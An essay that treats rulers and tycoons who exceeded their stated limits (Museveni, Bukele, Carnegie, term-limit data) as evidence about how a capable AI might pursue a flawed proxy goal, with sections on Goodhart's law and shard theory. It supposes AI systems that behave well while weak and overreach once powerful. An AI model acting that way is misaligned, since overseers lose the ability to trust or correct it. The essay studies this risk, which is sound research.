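# How people behave when their power grows, as evidence about goal pursuit in capable AI

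## What it means to pursue a substitute goal too far

People want money, public office and reputation largely because these bring comfort, safety, free time, the chance to get something done, and the respect of people whose opinion matters to them. A proxy is something a person pursues because it usually goes along with what they actually value. More money, for example, usually makes most people's lives somewhat better, so someone who simply tries to earn more will do about as well as someone who keeps asking what a good life needs.

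Some people end up with far more money or authority than they had when they formed their aims, and some of them keep accumulating past the point at which they once said they would stop. This is proxy pursuit if the money or authority has stopped serving the value it stood for. AI safety researchers are interested in such people because AI systems may behave similarly. Developers train these systems towards goals that only approximate what the developers want, and the approximation may hold while a system is weak and fail once it is capable (whether that would end in disaster is disputed). Many people have seen their power grow enormously within a lifetime, and what they did with it is some evidence, better for some questions than for others, about how a mind with imperfect goals uses new means.

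### Mill and Hobbes

People can come to want a means for its own sake, as John Stuart Mill observed of money in *Utilitarianism* (1863). He argued that money in itself has no more appeal than a heap of glittering pebbles and is worth only what it buys. Yet "the desire to possess it is often stronger than the desire to use it", he wrote, and that desire can keep growing while the desires for everything money would buy are fading. Mill explained this by association, because money has accompanied so many satisfactions that people come to desire it directly. He thought the same of power and fame, except that these also give some immediate pleasure. They help so much in getting everything else that in some people the desire for them outgrows all other desires.

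Mill did not think people were mistaken to desire money for itself, because he thought the means had become part of the end. Having money is now part of such a person's happiness, as music is for someone who loves music. He approved of these acquired desires up to the point where they do the general happiness more harm than good, and he added that the love of money, power or fame often makes a person a danger to others. In the chapter *Hedonism* of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore objected that Mill could not say both that people desire money for itself and that they desire nothing but happiness, a contradiction he called "naked and glaring". Whoever is right, Mill's account leaves a practical problem. If a rich man's values have truly come to include money, he is making no mistake by those values, and an outsider who says that he has gone too far needs some standard other than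 the man's current wishes.

In the same chapter, Mill describes a plainer case, in which people keep pursuing a purpose out of habit after the desire behind it has gone, sometimes against their own deliberate preference. Such a person keeps earning money without having come to love it.

Thomas Hobbes had offered a different explanation two centuries earlier. In *Of the Difference of Manners*, the eleventh chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he attributed to people in general a "perpetual and restless desire of power after power" that ends only when they die. Greed is sometimes the cause, he wrote, but a man content with moderate power may also seek more because he cannot be sure of keeping what he has without it. This is why kings, the most powerful people, busy themselves with securing their power through laws at home and wars abroad. Hobbes was describing an instrumental reason to seek power,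 which means wanting it as a means to something else, as when a president clings to office because his successor might jail him.

The same conduct can be explained in at least two ways. Mill would say that the person's desire has changed, while Hobbes would say that the person still wants a safe and tolerable life but is now in a more dangerous position. The two cases look much alike from outside, which is a large part of why powerful people are hard to interpret.

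### Goodhart's law and a worked example

Goodhart's law describes a narrower form of this problem in economics. Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that any statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023) opens with a standard example from schools. Once test scores become targets, teachers may teach to the test, and the scores stop reflecting the quality of education.

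*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. The most relevant to people who gain power is extremal Goodhart. The proxy and the value it stands for agree over the ordinary range but diverge at the extremes, because extreme values of the proxy tend to occur in conditions very different from those in which the agreement was observed. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts this with a milder failure, in which a basketball team drafts players on height alone. Height is an imperfect guide to skill, so some picks will disappoint, but the imperfection is there from the beginning and a sensible manager can allow for it. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because it involves a sharp change as the scale increases.

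Suppose that having x units of money is worth x − x²/200 to a person. When x is small, the squared term hardly matters, and at x = 10 it reduces the value by only 0.5. Someone who had only observed people with 10 units or less would reasonably conclude that money and value are equal to within five per cent. Manheim and Garrabrant describe this error in machine learning. A modeller assumes a simple relationship because the higher-order terms are small in the region observed, and selection then moves towards regions where those terms matter.

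Two agents can each choose any x up to some limit. One pursues value and the other pursues the proxy, x. The limit represents their optimisation power, meaning how wide a range of outcomes they can search and bring about. If the limit is 50, both choose 50, because value is still rising there, and both obtain a value of 37.5. If the limit is 300, the agent pursuing value stops at 100, where value peaks at 50. The agent pursuing x goes to 300 and obtains a value of 300 − 450 = −150.

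| Limit on x | Value-pursuer chooses | Value obtained | Proxy-pursuer chooses | Value obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 37.5 | 50 | 37.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 110 | 100 | 50 | 110 | 49.5 |
| 200 | 100 | 50 | 200 | 0 |
| 300 | 100 | 50 | 300 | −150 |

The agents behave the same way when their limit is 100 or less, so watching them for longer would not tell them apart. Their behavior differs only above 100, and a small increase is not enough to reveal the difference. At a limit of 110, the proxy-pursuer overshoots by ten and loses half a point, which any noise in the observations would hide. A person's good conduct with little power is therefore poor evidence of how they would behave with much more.

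The size of the disaster at 300 depends on the assumed shape of the curve. If value had levelled off at 50 instead of turning down, the proxy-pursuer would only have wasted some effort. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure, meaning how often very large gaps occur. Long tails make harm more likely. For private wealth, levelling off is arguably the more natural picture, since a hundredth house does its owner little good and not much damage. Mill saw that the damage to other people is a separate matter, and it may keep rising after the owner stops benefiting.

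In some cases, pushing the proxy remains the best policy at any scale. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives an example. If two positively correlated quantities jointly follow a normal distribution and only one is observable, picking the highest observable value is still the best way to get a high value of the other. The article says that divergence should generally grow with an agent's power, because a stronger agent searches more options and finds smaller flaws in its goal, but it concedes that nobody had yet written out the exact conditions convincingly. Whether people given great means behave like the proxy-pursuer in the table, and how much is lost when they do, are therefore questions of fact.

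### Why human conduct might bear on AI

Shard theory tries to learn about AI directly from the way people acquire their values. In *Shard Theory*, a series of online essays, Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) propose that a person's values are many separate influences on decisions, called shards. Each shard becomes active in certain contexts, and each formed because a reward strengthened the thoughts that led to the reward. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, uses the example of a friend's smile. Seeing the smile is rewarding, the brain credits the decision to spend time with the friend, and the person comes to want the friend's company. On this view a person does not maximise any one quantity, and the proxy-pursuer in the table may be a poor model of anybody, since the wish for money has to compete with attachments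 to family, rest and good name. Pope and Turner treat people as evidence about AI because people are general intelligences that care about things in the world, so some process must produce such care, and researchers can study it. They also believe that this process, learning within a lifetime, has much in common with the training of AI systems. The podcast AXRP (2023) used that resemblance to introduce the theory.

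One reply is that people treat each other tolerably because they have roughly equal power, and that the lesson would not carry over to something much stronger than everyone around it. *Alignment is social*, a 2025 position paper, similarly focuses on the group rather than the individual, starting from the premise that every human society has to induce self-interested people to act in ways that are good for others. If much of that pressure comes from employers, courts, voters and neighbours, then ordinary decent behaviour shows rather little about a person's values, and people who have outgrown those checks are better evidence.

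### What counts as a case

A ruler who stays in office for decades, or a man with a hundred billion dollars, is not for that reason alone an example of proxy pursuit. Three things must be true:

1. *An earlier endorsement.* Before gaining the power, the person stated a limit or an aim.
2. *A large growth in means.* The person's wealth, authority or reach then increased many times over.
3. *Conduct beyond the limit.* With the new means, the person went on increasing the proxy past the stated limit or against the stated aim.

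A person's own endorsement of a limit answers the difficulty in Mill's account. If a billionaire has endorsed a limit on his wealth, an observer who says he has too much money can judge him by his own standard. Otherwise the observer is only giving an opinion about how much is enough. Some endorsements are much easier to check than others. A number of years in office or a sum of money is definite, while a promise to serve the people is compatible with almost any length of tenure. And a person who has never had much power can only guess how he will behave with a lot of it, so even a sincere and precise limit is partly a prediction.

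The growth in power must be large, because in the table, doubling the limit from 50 to 100 reveals nothing. If a person's means multiply and he still stops where he said he would, that is evidence against the idea that power generally exposes people as pursuing a proxy. His case deserves the same weight as that of a person who broke his word, although biographers write about restraint less often.

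### Five other explanations

A case can meet all three conditions without showing that anyone chased a proxy past its use.

Power does not go to people at random. Hobbes observed that men with a strong opinion of their own wisdom in government are disposed to ambition, because without public employment they lose the honour of that wisdom. If the people who reach high office are disproportionately those who always wanted office for itself, this selection effect means their later conduct shows who rises and very little about how rising changes a person. A limit that someone stated earlier helps somewhat, since it lets us compare the person with their own past. Assigning power or money by lot is better, because we can then compare the people who received it with those who did not.

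People also hold on to power for security, as Hobbes described. A president who promised to serve two terms may find in his ninth year that leaving means prosecution. Staying in office then protects his liberty, which he valued all along, so he resembles someone still pursuing his original values in changed circumstances. If he accumulates power more slowly once he is safe, that supports the view that he wants it as a means. If he turns down a credible guarantee of safety, that is evidence against it. Hobbes thought that kings who achieve security move on to a new desire, some for fame from new conquest, others for ease and sensual pleasure, and others for admiration.

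Rivals can push a person or a company over a limit too. Hobbes held that competition for riches, honour and command leads to conflict because each competitor gets his way by subduing or supplanting the other. In a modern market, a company that declines a source of revenue may lose ground to companies that accept it, even if its founders would prefer to decline. But competition can also restrain a company. According to an interview about the *Dead rats* article (University of Bonn, 2023), a firm whose internal performance indicators led it to make unusable products would not survive, and managers who know this keep a watch on their indicators. Gaining a monopoly should therefore help a firm stay within its limit if rivals were pushing it past that limit, but make matters worse if rivals were restraining it.

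People also change their minds for good reasons. Someone who sets a limit at thirty knows little about what they could do with greater means, and may sincerely conclude at sixty that the limit was wrong. A test that counted every revision as a failure would condemn most moral learning. But a person who has come to love money for itself, as Mill described, will also say they have changed their mind, and will probably believe it. Three questions can help distinguish the two cases. They are whether the new reasons appeared before the limit got in the way or only afterwards, whether those reasons would have persuaded the person when they set the limit, and whether the new view ever requires its holder to give anything up. Mill's creature of habit is easier to judge, because he acts against a deliberate preference that he still holds.

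The first statement may have been a lie. Anyone who needs votes, investors or allies gains by promising restraint, and an agent that can reach only 50 gives up nothing by promising to stop at 100. If the person was lying, gaining power changed nothing about them except that they no longer needed to pretend. Such a case can't show whether power changes values, but it is highly relevant to whether good behaviour under limited power predicts good behaviour under great power, because an observer who trusted the promise would have predicted wrongly. Statements that the speaker wrote in private, or that went against their interests at the time, deserve more trust than a campaign pledge.

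More than one of these explanations may be true of the same person, and one can produce another. A ruler who first overstays out of love for the office makes enemies by doing so, and from then on has a real reason to fear leaving. Ten years later, a historian will find that the ruler had an instrumental need to stay and that it resulted from proxy pursuit. To see this, the historian has to establish when the danger arose and whether the ruler's refusal to leave created it.

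## Yoweri Museveni and other rulers who stayed past their limits

Yoweri Museveni became president of Uganda in January 1986, at the head of a rebel army. That year he said that the problem of Africa, and of Uganda in particular, was not the people but "leaders who want to overstay in power". He has been president ever since, and began another five-year term in May 2026. His long rule plainly contradicts that remark, although the remark was a weaker commitment than people who quote it tend to assume.

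### Forty years in Uganda

Museveni accused Milton Obote of rigging the 1980 election, took up arms in 1981 and won the war in 1986. Capital FM's *He once criticised African leaders who cling to power*, a reprinted BBC profile, places his remark about leaders overstaying in a 1986 collection of his writing, while a writer in Geeska places it in his swearing-in speech. By either account he already held power when he made it. The remark required nothing of him, since he named no number of years and was complaining about other people. At some point he also promised to retire and look after his long-horned Ankole cattle, according to AFP's *Museveni, once a critic of clinging to power, still seeking election* (2026).

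Museveni's early record was good. Over ten years the economy grew by an average of more than 6 per cent a year, primary school enrolment doubled, and HIV levels fell after an anti-AIDS campaign that he led. Western governments admired him until 1998, when Uganda and Rwanda invaded the Democratic Republic of Congo to support rebels there. Around that time critics began to complain that he was growing less tolerant of opposing views, and it became clear that he did not mean to leave office.

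Uganda's constitution limited a president to two terms. Parliament repealed the limit in 2005, not long after the musician Bob Geldof had publicly told Museveni that his time was up. The interviewer in Prospect's *Mini interview* (2005) thought Museveni challenged the belief that development requires democracy, because Uganda had sharply reduced poverty as a one-party state. After winning his fifth election, in 2016, Museveni told the BBC that "we" did not believe in presidential term limits. A year later parliament also abolished the age limit for presidential candidates. *Overstaying Their Welcome*, a Freedom House report (Grothe and Vaughan, 2026), notes that Museveni was then 73.

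In January 2026 Museveni stood for a seventh term. According to Index on Censorship's *When the saviour becomes the monster* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, he switched off the internet before voting began and kept it off for days after the result. The official count gave him 71.65 per cent of the vote and his main opponent, Bobi Wine, 24.72 per cent. bne IntelliNews' *President Museveni extends Uganda rule to four decades* (2026) reports that turnout was 52 per cent, the lowest since multiparty politics returned. Wine rejected the result, hid for two months and then left the country. General Muhoozi Kainerugaba, Museveni's son and the commander of the armed forces, announced that 30 "terrorists" from Wine's party had been killed. Museveni took the oath on 12 May, at 81.

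Museveni has explained his long rule in several ways. He once said that as a party member he did what his party wanted, though VICE's *Uganda’s President of 28 Years Doesn’t Want to Retire* suggests that he had far more say than that. *Museveni says exit is up to voters* (Kipkemoi, 2026) reports that when a journalist asked him in January 2026 whether he meant to be president for life, he replied that this was for the people to decide. In another interview that month, he asked why a country serious about its problems would not make use of him while he was neither dead nor senile (Sahara Reporters, *Ugandan Leader Museveni Defends About 40 Years In Office*, 2026). In his speeches he often compares himself to a farmer told to leave his plantation just as it starts to bear fruit.

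Museveni's appeals to party and voters are hard to credit, because he dominates the party and security forces arrest the people who run against him. The plantation argument is his own reason for staying. A president may sincerely decide after twenty years that a limit was a mistake, but Museveni's new view never requires him to give anything up. The argument would also justify staying indefinitely, since he could claim that success needs protecting or that failure means he needs more time. Obote could have used the same argument against the rebels in 1985, and Museveni would not have accepted it.

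It is harder to judge whether holding office still serves the purposes he had in 1986. Uganda has had a long period of peace under him. His party's spokesman points out that the country was once one of the region's largest sources of refugees and now takes in more than any of its neighbours. One supporter told the BBC that he would vote for Museveni because "he has kept us alive for all these years". But there have also been prosecutions of opponents and shootings at rallies, and youth unemployment is 43 per cent. A critic can fairly say that he abandoned what he said about overstaying. It is much less certain that staying brought Uganda no further benefit, partly because nobody can observe what a successor would have done.

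### El Salvador's change of rules

In June 2013, Nayib Bukele, now president of El Salvador, was mayor of Nuevo Cuscatlán, a small town on the edge of the capital. He said on a programme called *El bar de Patico* that under the constitution nobody could hold the presidency "twice in a row". He added that someone could be president eighty times, but not consecutively, and that the rule was meant to stop a president from using his power to stay in power. His words appear in El Salvador Now's *Bukele in 2013* (2023), which reproduces an article from the newspaper *El Diario de Hoy*. When TIME told him in June 2024 that he had once explained the ban, Bukele agreed.

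Nayib Bukele became president of El Salvador in 2019. On 1 May 2021 the legislature, which his party had just won control of, removed every judge of the constitutional court and appointed new ones the same day without following the required procedure. Four months later the new judges ruled that a president could serve consecutive terms. Olmedo (2025), in *From Term Limits to No Limits*, counts six provisions of the constitution that contradict the ruling.

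The constitution barred anyone who had been president "in the immediately preceding period" from being a candidate, and the judges took this to exclude the previous president but not the sitting one. Bukele told TIME that the ruling opened a possibility that had not existed before, that "obviously we saw that as an opportunity", and that he decided to run a little less than a year later, after weighing family matters. He did not mention at that point in the interview who had appointed the judges.

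The judges' reading of the constitution still barred a third consecutive term. While campaigning for his second term, Bukele said in an online audio session that he was allowed to run only for a second term and was not seeking a third, Centroamérica 360 reported. In June 2024, three weeks into the new term, he told TIME that the constitution did not let him run again and that he and his wife had agreed this would be his last term.

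On 31 July 2025 the legislature took less than four hours to remove the ban, by 57 votes to 3. It also lengthened the presidential term from five years to six, abolished the run-off round and brought the next election forward to 2027. Reuters reported that Bukele told a Spanish YouTuber that December that he would stay for ten more years if it were up to him, and that he had at first agreed with his wife to leave politics in 2029.

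When critics objected to the amendment, Bukele replied that Canada, Britain, Germany, Japan and many other countries also permit indefinite re-election (ZOL FM, *Nayib Bukele defiende la reelección indefinida en El Salvador*). Nearly all of them have parliamentary governments. Grothe and Vaughan explain that the comparison fails because a prime minister keeps office only while the legislature has confidence in him, and lawmakers can replace him at any time. El Salvador's president does not need the legislature's confidence to stay in office, and Bukele's party and its allies hold 57 of its 60 seats.

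In 2013 he was a small-town mayor describing the law as it applied to another president, so he made no promise about himself. But the reason he gave for the rule applies exactly to him. His agreement with his wife did set a dated personal limit, and about eighteen months later he spoke of wanting another decade. The promise was also useful to him because it came just after a re-election that many lawyers considered unconstitutional. So far he has removed the obstacle to staying past 2029 and said he would like to stay, but he has not yet done so.

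He is also popular. He won about 85 per cent of the vote in 2024, and Olmedo cites a survey in which 67.3 per cent of Salvadorans had some or a lot of confidence in him, although 57.9 per cent thought it likely that criticising him or the government could bring them trouble. If a president originally aimed to do what voters want, a third term could serve that aim. That defence does not apply to the reason he gave in 2013, because a rule meant to stop presidents from entrenching themselves matters most when the president is strong.

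### How often presidents try to stay

Journalists rarely profile a president who retires on schedule, so famous cases are a poor guide to how often presidents stay past their limits. For *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (2020), Versteeg, Horley and colleagues took all the countries that had presidential term limits at any time since 2000, identified each year in which a president's last permitted term expired, and investigated what happened in the run-up. They found 234 expiries in 106 countries up to August 2018.

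About a third of the presidents who reached the end of their final term tried to stay, or about half if the strongest democracies are excluded. The 60 who tried were only a quarter of the 234 presidents, evidently because some of the others lost power or died before their terms ran out. None of the 60 ignored the constitution outright. They used the legal methods below, and Versteeg and colleagues think this is because a term limit is such a clear rule that anyone can see when a president has broken it.

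| Method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Having the courts reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Installing a successor the president can control | 6 | 2 |
| Adopting a new constitution and restarting the count | 5 | 5 |
| Postponing elections | 3 | 3 |

One in three attempts to stay past a term limit failed, usually because of public resistance. Protesters in Burkina Faso and Paraguay set fire to their parliaments. Colombia's constitutional court is the only court that has stopped an attempt, when it prevented Álvaro Uribe from running a third time. Courts helped the president in 30 per cent of the attempts that succeeded. El Salvador has now used two of the methods in the table, the courts in 2021 and a constitutional amendment in 2025.

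The figure of one half counts attempts, so it doesn't measure how many presidents wanted to stay in power. Versteeg and colleagues do not count Jerry Rawlings of Ghana, who later admitted that he had wanted to overstay but did nothing because he knew it would never succeed. Presidents of strong democracies seldom try. They may want office less, but they also know they would lose. An attempt also doesn't always show that the president wanted to stay, since in six of the 60 cases the intended beneficiary was a past or future president.

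Presidents who stay past their limits tend to say that others want them to stay. In Rwanda, 3.6 million of roughly six million voters signed petitions in 2015 asking parliament to let Paul Kagame run again, and 98.9 per cent then approved the change in a referendum. Kagame said nothing about his intentions until the change had passed. He then presented his candidacy as a somewhat reluctant response to the people's will.

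The same study offers some evidence about selection, the possibility that power-hungry people are the ones who get the job. In 46 of the 60 attempts, the leader had first come to power through a democratic election, so most attempts were not made by soldiers who had seized power. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies, an American research institute, has found that African leaders who took power by unconstitutional means, as Museveni did, tend to break term limits later. The two findings are compatible because most presidents are elected, so most of those who try to stay will have been elected too. Comparing the risk for elected and unelected leaders would require the share of elected leaders among the presidents who left on time.

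As of July 2026, Grothe and Vaughan count at least 36 countries whose current heads of state have changed the rules to stay in office or have benefited from such a change. They also count six countries where presidents cleared the way to a longer stay in 2025. More than 85 per cent of the presidents seeking to prolong their time in office govern countries that Freedom House rates "Not Free". Grothe and Vaughan counted sitting rulers, not expired terms, so their figures don't show whether the one-third share has risen since 2018.

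### Presidents who left on time

Half of the presidents outside the strongest democracies made no recorded attempt to stay past their term limits. *Constitutional Term Limits for African Leaders* (Africa Center for Strategic Studies, 2024) lists the first leader in each country to obey a two-term limit, including Daniel arap Moi of Kenya in 2002, Joaquim Chissano of Mozambique in 2005, Festus Mogae of Botswana in 2008, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia in 2018 and Muhammadu Buhari of Nigeria in 2023. Because they were the first, these presidents had no predecessor whose example would have shamed them into leaving.

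Some presidents left office because they had no real choice, so their departures are evidence about institutions but reveal little about what the men wanted. Frederick Chiluba of Zambia dropped an amendment the day before it was to be introduced in parliament, when he realised that he might lose. NDI's *Holding the Line* reports that Joseph Kabila stepped down in the Democratic Republic of Congo in January 2019, two years late, after demonstrations, opposition in the senate and diplomatic pressure. In Senegal the constitutional council stopped Macky Sall from delaying the election of February 2024, and in Indonesia members of the ruling coalition kept Joko Widodo from a third term.

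A president's restraint counts for more when his own side offers him the chance to stay. In 2008, supporters of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva proposed an amendment that would have let him seek a third consecutive term in Brazil, and he dismissed the idea. Members of Mohamed Ould Abdel Aziz's party in Mauritania petitioned to remove term limits, but he left in 2019. Versteeg and colleagues observe that it was hard to predict what he would do until he had gone. Mogae has defended term limits as well as observing them. When an interviewer for DW's *Africa's authoritarian leaders* raised Museveni's opinion that term limits should not be an issue in a democracy, Mogae disagreed and said that Museveni was one of the leaders he cites as an example.

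None of these people can be shown to have been as free to stay in office as Museveni was in 2005. But they held the same kind of office under the same kind of limit, and several of them could at least have tried to stay. If great power reliably made people want more of it, there should be fewer leaders like them.

### Whether leaving is dangerous

Hobbes's explanation would fit a president who stays in office only to avoid prison, exile or death. Archigos, a dataset by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, can be used to check how real that danger is. It covers the leaders of 188 countries from 1875 to 2004 and includes how each leader took and lost power and what had become of him one year later.

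About 8 per cent of leaders who left office in a regular manner suffered exile, jail or death, compared with 80 per cent of those who lost office irregularly, for example in a coup. The dissertation *Leadership Transitions and Survival* reports that coups made up more than half of the roughly 145 irregular exits in the Archigos dataset between 1945 and 2015. The usual threat to a ruler therefore comes from men with weapons and access to the palace, and staying in office does not remove it.

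As a rough calculation from these figures, suppose a ruler wants only to avoid exile, jail and violent death. If he leaves when his term ends, his risk is 0.08. If he stays, he may die in office of natural causes, with probability d, lose office irregularly, with probability p, or leave in the regular way later. His risk is then 0.8p + 0.08(1 − p − d). This is lower than 0.08 only if p is less than d/9, so a natural death in office has to be more than nine times as likely as a coup or a revolt. By that standard, most rulers who overstay out of fear are making a mistake.

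Trying to overstay can provoke a coup. In Guinea, Alpha Condé used a new constitution to reset his count of terms and won a third term in October 2020. Soldiers removed him the next year. In Honduras, Manuel Zelaya was still trying to hold a referendum on term limits in 2009 when the army arrested him and sent him abroad.

The average of 8 per cent understates the risk for some rulers. Leaders who leave office in a regular manner come disproportionately from countries where it is safe to do so, and a president who has jailed his opponents cannot expect the same treatment. If a ruler's risk on leaving is 40 per cent, the same calculation makes staying safer whenever he is more likely to die naturally in office than to lose it by force. That is easy to believe of Museveni at 81, with a loyal army, but it was much less likely when he was 60 and Uganda removed its term limit.

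Exile also varies widely, and it can be pleasant. According to Krcmaric's *I'll Be Back?*, it has been the second most common fate for leaders after office over the past 140 years. Idi Amin, whose eight years in power in Uganda left an estimated 400,000 people dead, fled in 1979 and lived in comfort in Saudi Arabia until he died. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya faced a similar rebellion in 2011 but fought to the death, although several states had offered him sanctuary. Krcmaric asks what changed between 1979 and 2011. One suggestion is that the threat of international prosecution kept Gaddafi fighting. If so, he may have doubted that any host could protect him for long, and his refusal does not show that he preferred power to safety.

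There is some evidence that rulers respond to what they expect to happen to them after they lose office. In *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, Debs and Goemans built a formal model of leaders who bargain with foreign enemies while worrying about their own futures. In the model, the less punishing it is to lose office, the more a leader will concede for a peaceful settlement. The theory correctly predicted which kinds of non-democratic government become involved in wars. Decisions about retirement may work differently from decisions about war, but a ruler who makes concessions when losing office is less frightening is at least partly moved by fear.

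### Fear and love of office

A ruler may stay because he fears what will happen if he leaves or because he loves the office, and the order of events is often the best evidence of which. In Uganda, the danger mostly came after the signs that Museveni would stay. According to the BBC profile, former associates broke with him once it became clear that he did not intend to leave, and the security agencies turned on them when they did. Kizza Besigye, who had been his doctor, first ran against him in 2001. Besigye has been arrested and prosecuted many times since, and is now in jail on treason charges, which he denies. By staying, Museveni created much of whatever danger a government led by such people would now pose to him. The main exception is the war in Congo, which began before the term limit was removed and might have given him reason to fear being held to account abroad.

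Bukele's case is less clear. He told TIME that he had traded his own security for that of Salvadorans, because drug traffickers and gang members now want to harm him. A former president with such enemies might well want to keep the state's protection. But he also said that the changes to the courts came before the campaign against the gangs, so the court that allowed re-election was in place before the worst of the danger. By his own account, he decided to run almost a year after the ruling, when the campaign was under way. Fear could therefore have played some part in his decision, though he has never given it as a reason.

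The position a ruler arranges for himself after his last term is also evidence of his motives. A ruler who wants only to be safe needs just a friendly successor and a quiet retirement. Faure Gnassingbé of Togo, also facing term limits, obtained a new constitution in 2024 and moved to a newly created post with sweeping executive authority and no term limit. Vladimir Putin became prime minister in 2008 while Dmitry Medvedev was president, and returned to the presidency in 2012. Both men kept far more power than that, which suggests that they wanted the power itself. But a frightened ruler might also keep power because a successor can turn on him, and four of the six attempts to install a controllable successor in the table above failed.

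Museveni told an audience during the 2026 election campaign that he had "a very safe address" to go to if he left power and that his concern was for Uganda, according to New Vision's *I have no problem leaving power, says Museveni*. A president who feared prison would be unlikely to say so, so the statement is weak evidence on its own. His circumstances are better evidence. His son, Kainerugaba, commands the army, his wife is a minister, and his party's majority in parliament is large enough to change the law in his favour if he asked. Few rulers have had a safer way out. If he hands over to Kainerugaba and retires, fear of a hostile successor will look like a good part of the explanation for why he stayed in office over the past twenty years, but it will not if he continues to give the orders.

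## Andrew Carnegie's limit on his fortune, and the Giving Pledge

At 33, the Scottish-born steelmaker Andrew Carnegie wrote down the income at which he would stop earning and the age at which he would leave business. He ignored both limits, stayed in business for three more decades, became the richest man in the world, and then gave most of the money away. It is hard to say whether he had come to want money for its own sake in those decades or had found a better reason to earn it. The Giving Pledge, a public promise to give away at least half of one's wealth, gives some sense of how common his conduct is. By 2025, 256 very rich individuals, couples and families had signed it.

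### The memo of 1868

Carnegie arrived in America at 13, in steerage, and started work in a textile mill for $1.20 a week. By the end of 1868, according to American Heritage's *The Rich Man's Burden And How Andrew Carnegie Unloaded It*, he had $400,000 in assets and an income of about $56,000 a year. One night that December, he added up his investments and wrote himself a note.

In *Carnegie's Memo to Self*, Carnegie gave himself two years to arrange his affairs so that they would reliably bring in at least $50,000 a year. He would "never earn" more than that or try to increase his fortune, and he would give any surplus each year to benevolent purposes. He planned to leave business at 35 and spend three years in Oxford getting a thorough education. He would then settle in London, buy control of a newspaper or review, and take part in public life, especially in education and "improvement of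 the poorer classes".

Carnegie set the limit because he feared what pursuing money would do to his character. He thought no idol was more debasing than money, and he knew his own temperament: "Whatever I engage in I must push inordinately". He therefore had to choose his pursuits carefully. If he went on much longer with his mind wholly on making money, he wrote, it "must degrade me beyond hope of permanent recovery".

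By the checklist used for Museveni and Bukele, Carnegie's memo is an unusually good earlier endorsement. He wrote it for himself, with nobody to impress, and the sum and the date are exact. He was also already earning that sum, so keeping the promise would have cost him money almost at once. Bukele, by contrast, gave up nothing in 2013 by explaining the limits on somebody else's presidency. The memo sets both a limit on money and a purpose for his life, and Carnegie treated the two differently.

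### Thirty-two more years in business

Carnegie turned 35 in 1870 and did not retire. By 1900 his steel company was strong enough to threaten the steel and railway interests of the banker J. P. Morgan. In February 1901 Morgan offered to buy it and quickly accepted Carnegie's price of $480 million for the whole company, of which Carnegie owned only a share. Carnegie's own bonds and other investments then paid him more than $15 million a year, 300 times the income at which he had meant to stop. The increase was not due to inflation, since American prices were lower in 1901 than in 1868.

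He had not given away the surplus each year either. By 1889 his gifts consisted of a swimming bath and a library for Dunfermline, his birthplace; a library for a Pennsylvania steel town; a church organ; and $6,000 over five years for a university in Pittsburgh. American Heritage puts everything he gave before his retirement at $16.4 million, roughly one year's interest on his 1901 fortune.

How Carnegie made his money matters too, because he had promised in the memo to help the poorer classes. In 1892 a union contract was about to expire at his plant in Homestead, outside Pittsburgh, and Henry Clay Frick was running the company for him. Milestone Documents' *Andrew Carnegie* describes how, before leaving for his annual holiday in Scotland, Carnegie told Frick to "take care of" the union, then repeatedly sent telegrams supporting Frick's refusal to give way. Frick locked the workers out, fortified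 the plant and hired armed guards from the Pinkerton agency. Guards and workers fired on each other on 6 July, and nine men died. Carnegie said Frick had misunderstood him, but the public blamed Carnegie.

In 1889, three years before the Homestead strike, Carnegie published *Wealth*, an essay justifying great fortunes. He argued that free competition serves humanity best and inevitably concentrates wealth in a few hands, so the only open question is what those few should do with it. He considered three options. They could leave it to their families, which he thought was bad for the heirs. They could leave it to the public when they died, but he thought they deserved no credit for that, since they might well have kept the money if they could have taken it with them. Or they could administer it for the public while they lived. He recommended the last, because he believed a large sum in capable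 hands could do more for people than the same sum divided into small amounts. He thought a rich man should live modestly, provide moderately for his dependants, and treat the rest as a trust fund to be used for the public.

Carnegie's 1889 essay distinguishes a fortune from a "competence", meaning savings large enough to keep and educate a family in comfort. The $50,000 a year he set as his limit in 1868 was surely a competence, and he had meant to stop earning once it was secure. The essay argues that a man's money beyond a competence morally belongs to other people, but it sets no point at which he should stop making more.

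### Why he did not stop

The simplest explanation is that he became consumed by making money, as he had feared. He had privately promised to keep to an exact limit and exceeded it by a factor of 300, and for the first two decades he seems to have had no better argument for doing so. Competition can explain why a steel company has to keep growing, but not why Carnegie had to keep owning one. But he doesn't look much like Mill's man who has come to love money for itself, because he pursued other things just as hard when he took them up. In the 1890s he began collecting the Freedom of British cities, a civic honour, and once received six in six days. He ended with 57, while the previous record, held by Gladstone, was fourteen.

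Milestone Documents takes the kinder view that retirement finally let Carnegie fulfil the purposes of the memo. This is partly right, since he spent $60.4 million on 2,509 free public libraries, which fits his old wish to take part in the education of the poor. But the memo did not determine when he retired. Frick tried to take control of the company in 1899 and 1900, which angered Carnegie and made him reconsider his career shortly before Morgan made an offer. Without Frick and Morgan, he might have stayed in business. And by 65 he had missed the years of study he had planned for his thirties.

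The most favourable reading is that Carnegie changed his mind because he saw that he could do more good by earning more. If he had retired at 35 and given away the full $50,000 a year that his memo allowed until he died in 1919, he would have given about $2.5 million. In 1913 the New York Herald put his total gifts at $332 million, more than 130 times as much. If the purpose of the memo was to help people, breaking its limit served that purpose far better than keeping it would have.

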